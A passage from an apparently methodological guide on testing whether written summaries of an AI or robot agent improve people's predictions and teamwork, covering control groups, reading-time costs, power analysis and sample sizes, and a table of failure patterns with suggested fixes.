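6. **Test their predictions.** Take the summary away and ask what the robot will do in situations nobody has seen, and how sure they are. Half of each group should answer before the joint work and half after it, because the questions themselves may make people pay more attention to the robot.
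7. **Analyse novices and experts separately.** Also test whether the gain differs between them. A significant gain for novices and a non-significant one for experts is not enough to show that it does.
8. **Update the robot and repeat.** Give some of the people who read the summary a corrected version and leave the others with the old one. Compare both with people who never had a summary.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanation, because its results show how much people can guess. The group with the uninformative text controls for the possibility that reading anything about a robot makes people more careful or motivated. That text has to be true, since false statements would lower the group's score and make the real summary look better than it is. Random predictions served a similar purpose in the Overcooked experiment.

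*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses clips of randomly chosen moments as its comparison. Because these clips contain information about the agent, comparing a summary with them tests whether careful selection adds anything. A researcher with a new selection method needs this comparison as well.

Counting reading time can reverse the result. In the two-route example, a round takes 7.2 minutes without the summary and 6 minutes with it, after 12 minutes of reading. In one hour, people complete 8.3 rounds without the summary and 8 with it, but in two hours they complete 16.7 without it and 18 with it. A trial that measured time only after the reading would favour the summary in both cases, so the researcher should report both the time per round and the total for the session.

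The prediction questions need as much care as the summary. They should cover common situations and ones where a wrong guess would harm the person. A few should have surprising answers, so that people can't answer every question by common sense alone. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* give a good example for coding agents. A programmer may believe that the agent can't read files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to leave out, and so accidentally send sensitive data to an outside company. They also warn that results are hard to compare because researchers measure mental models in so many ways, from interviews to drawings. A team can at least compare its own results if it uses the same questions for each new version of a summary.

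A test of whether a summary helps people decide when to take over from an agent must let them leave the agent in control and must penalize needless takeovers. The driving study by Menkes and colleagues did neither.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If medics' average round times have a standard deviation of 1.6 minutes, a summary that saves 0.8 minutes a round has an effect of d = 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and a d of 0.8 is a large one.

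A study has 80% power if it would find a significant difference four times out of five when an effect of the given size exists. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 63 people per group, and an exact calculation gives 64. For d = 0.8, the formula gives about 25. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed.

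The table applies this to some studies of people and AI systems, assuming equal groups where the exact sizes aren't known.

| People per group | Example | Smallest effect found 80% of the time | Chance of finding a medium effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Editing the agent's decision tree in Overcooked | 1.3 | 19% |
| 20 | The written briefing on the AI-controlled aircraft | 0.9 | 34% |
| 25 | Descriptions of an AI's weak groups | 0.8 | 41% |
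| 37 | Summaries for copying and goal-inferring viewers | 0.66 | 56% |
| 64 | – | 0.5 | 80% |
| 100 | – | 0.4 | 94% |

These figures are for a simple comparison of two groups. Some of the studies took repeated measurements, which can raise their power. But a study with 20 people per group would miss a medium effect about two times in three, so finding no difference is weak evidence that a summary doesn't help.

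Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 10 people per group, a difference is significant only if the observed d is above about 0.94. If the true d is 0.5, every significant result in the summary's favour will show an effect at least about 1.9 times its true size.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests d = 0.4 as a first estimate of the smallest effect worth studying in psychology, and says that comparisons between groups need 100, 200 or more people. Few researchers in this area seem to calculate how many participants they need. According to *Have I Got the Power?*, most papers at recent conferences on human-robot interaction did not report such a calculation.

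The full trial needs 384 people: 192 novices and 192 experts, each split into three groups of 64. Showing that novices gain half a standard deviation more than experts takes about 125 people in each of the four groups compared, because the comparison combines the uncertainty in the novices' gain with the uncertainty in the experts' gain.

The measurements from step 2 can reduce these sample sizes. If people's scores when working alone have a correlation of 0.6 with their scores in the team, adjusting for the solo scores removes 36% of the variation in team scores. The trial then needs about 41 people per group instead of 64.

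A study can also use fewer participants by having each person work with two robots, one with a summary and one without, in random order. Brysbaert estimates that such a comparison needs just over 50 people in total at d = 0.4. The robots must be different, because people who have read a robot's summary would still know what it said when working with the same robot again. However, people may then mix up the two robots.

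A team of eight programmers can't run any of these trials, but it can give the briefing to four of them two weeks before the others and count overwritten edits in both groups. This comparison would reliably detect only a very large effect, but the team would see which advice people ignored.

### Signs of failure

A trial that finds no benefit is most useful if the pattern of results shows what to change.

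| Result | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence, poor prediction | The summary is persuasive but vague, or people generalise from it wrongly. | Ask people to explain their wrong answers, then add exceptions and contrasting examples. |
| Good prediction, no team gain | The facts don't change decisions, or people forget them while busy. | Cut facts that nobody uses, and replace others with live signals. |
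| Gains for novices only | Experts already know the content, or it distracts them. | Give experts a short list of exceptions. |
| The uninformative text works as well | People improved because they paid more attention, not because of the content. | Check whether the summary says anything specific to this agent. |
| An early gain that fades | People without a summary learned the same things on the job. | Shorten the summary, or keep it for people who will work with the agent only briefly. |
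| Fewer accidents but a lower score | The warnings made people too cautious, as may have happened with the aircraft briefing. | Say when it is safe to rely on the agent, and what delay costs. |
| After an update, the old summary is worse than none | People are relying on facts that are no longer true. | Withdraw it and tell people what has changed. |

When people predict an agent well but the team does no better, there are several possible causes, and a record of people's decisions can separate them. Suppose the medics predict the robot's route correctly in 90% of the test questions. If they acted on their predictions, they would meet it in about 10% of rounds. If they meet it in 30%, as often as someone who always goes south, they probably aren't using what they know, and a reminder at the depot door may help more than a better summary. If they meet it in only 10% of rounds and deliveries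 still don't rise, something else is limiting deliveries, such as a queue at the hospital, which no summary of the robot will fix.
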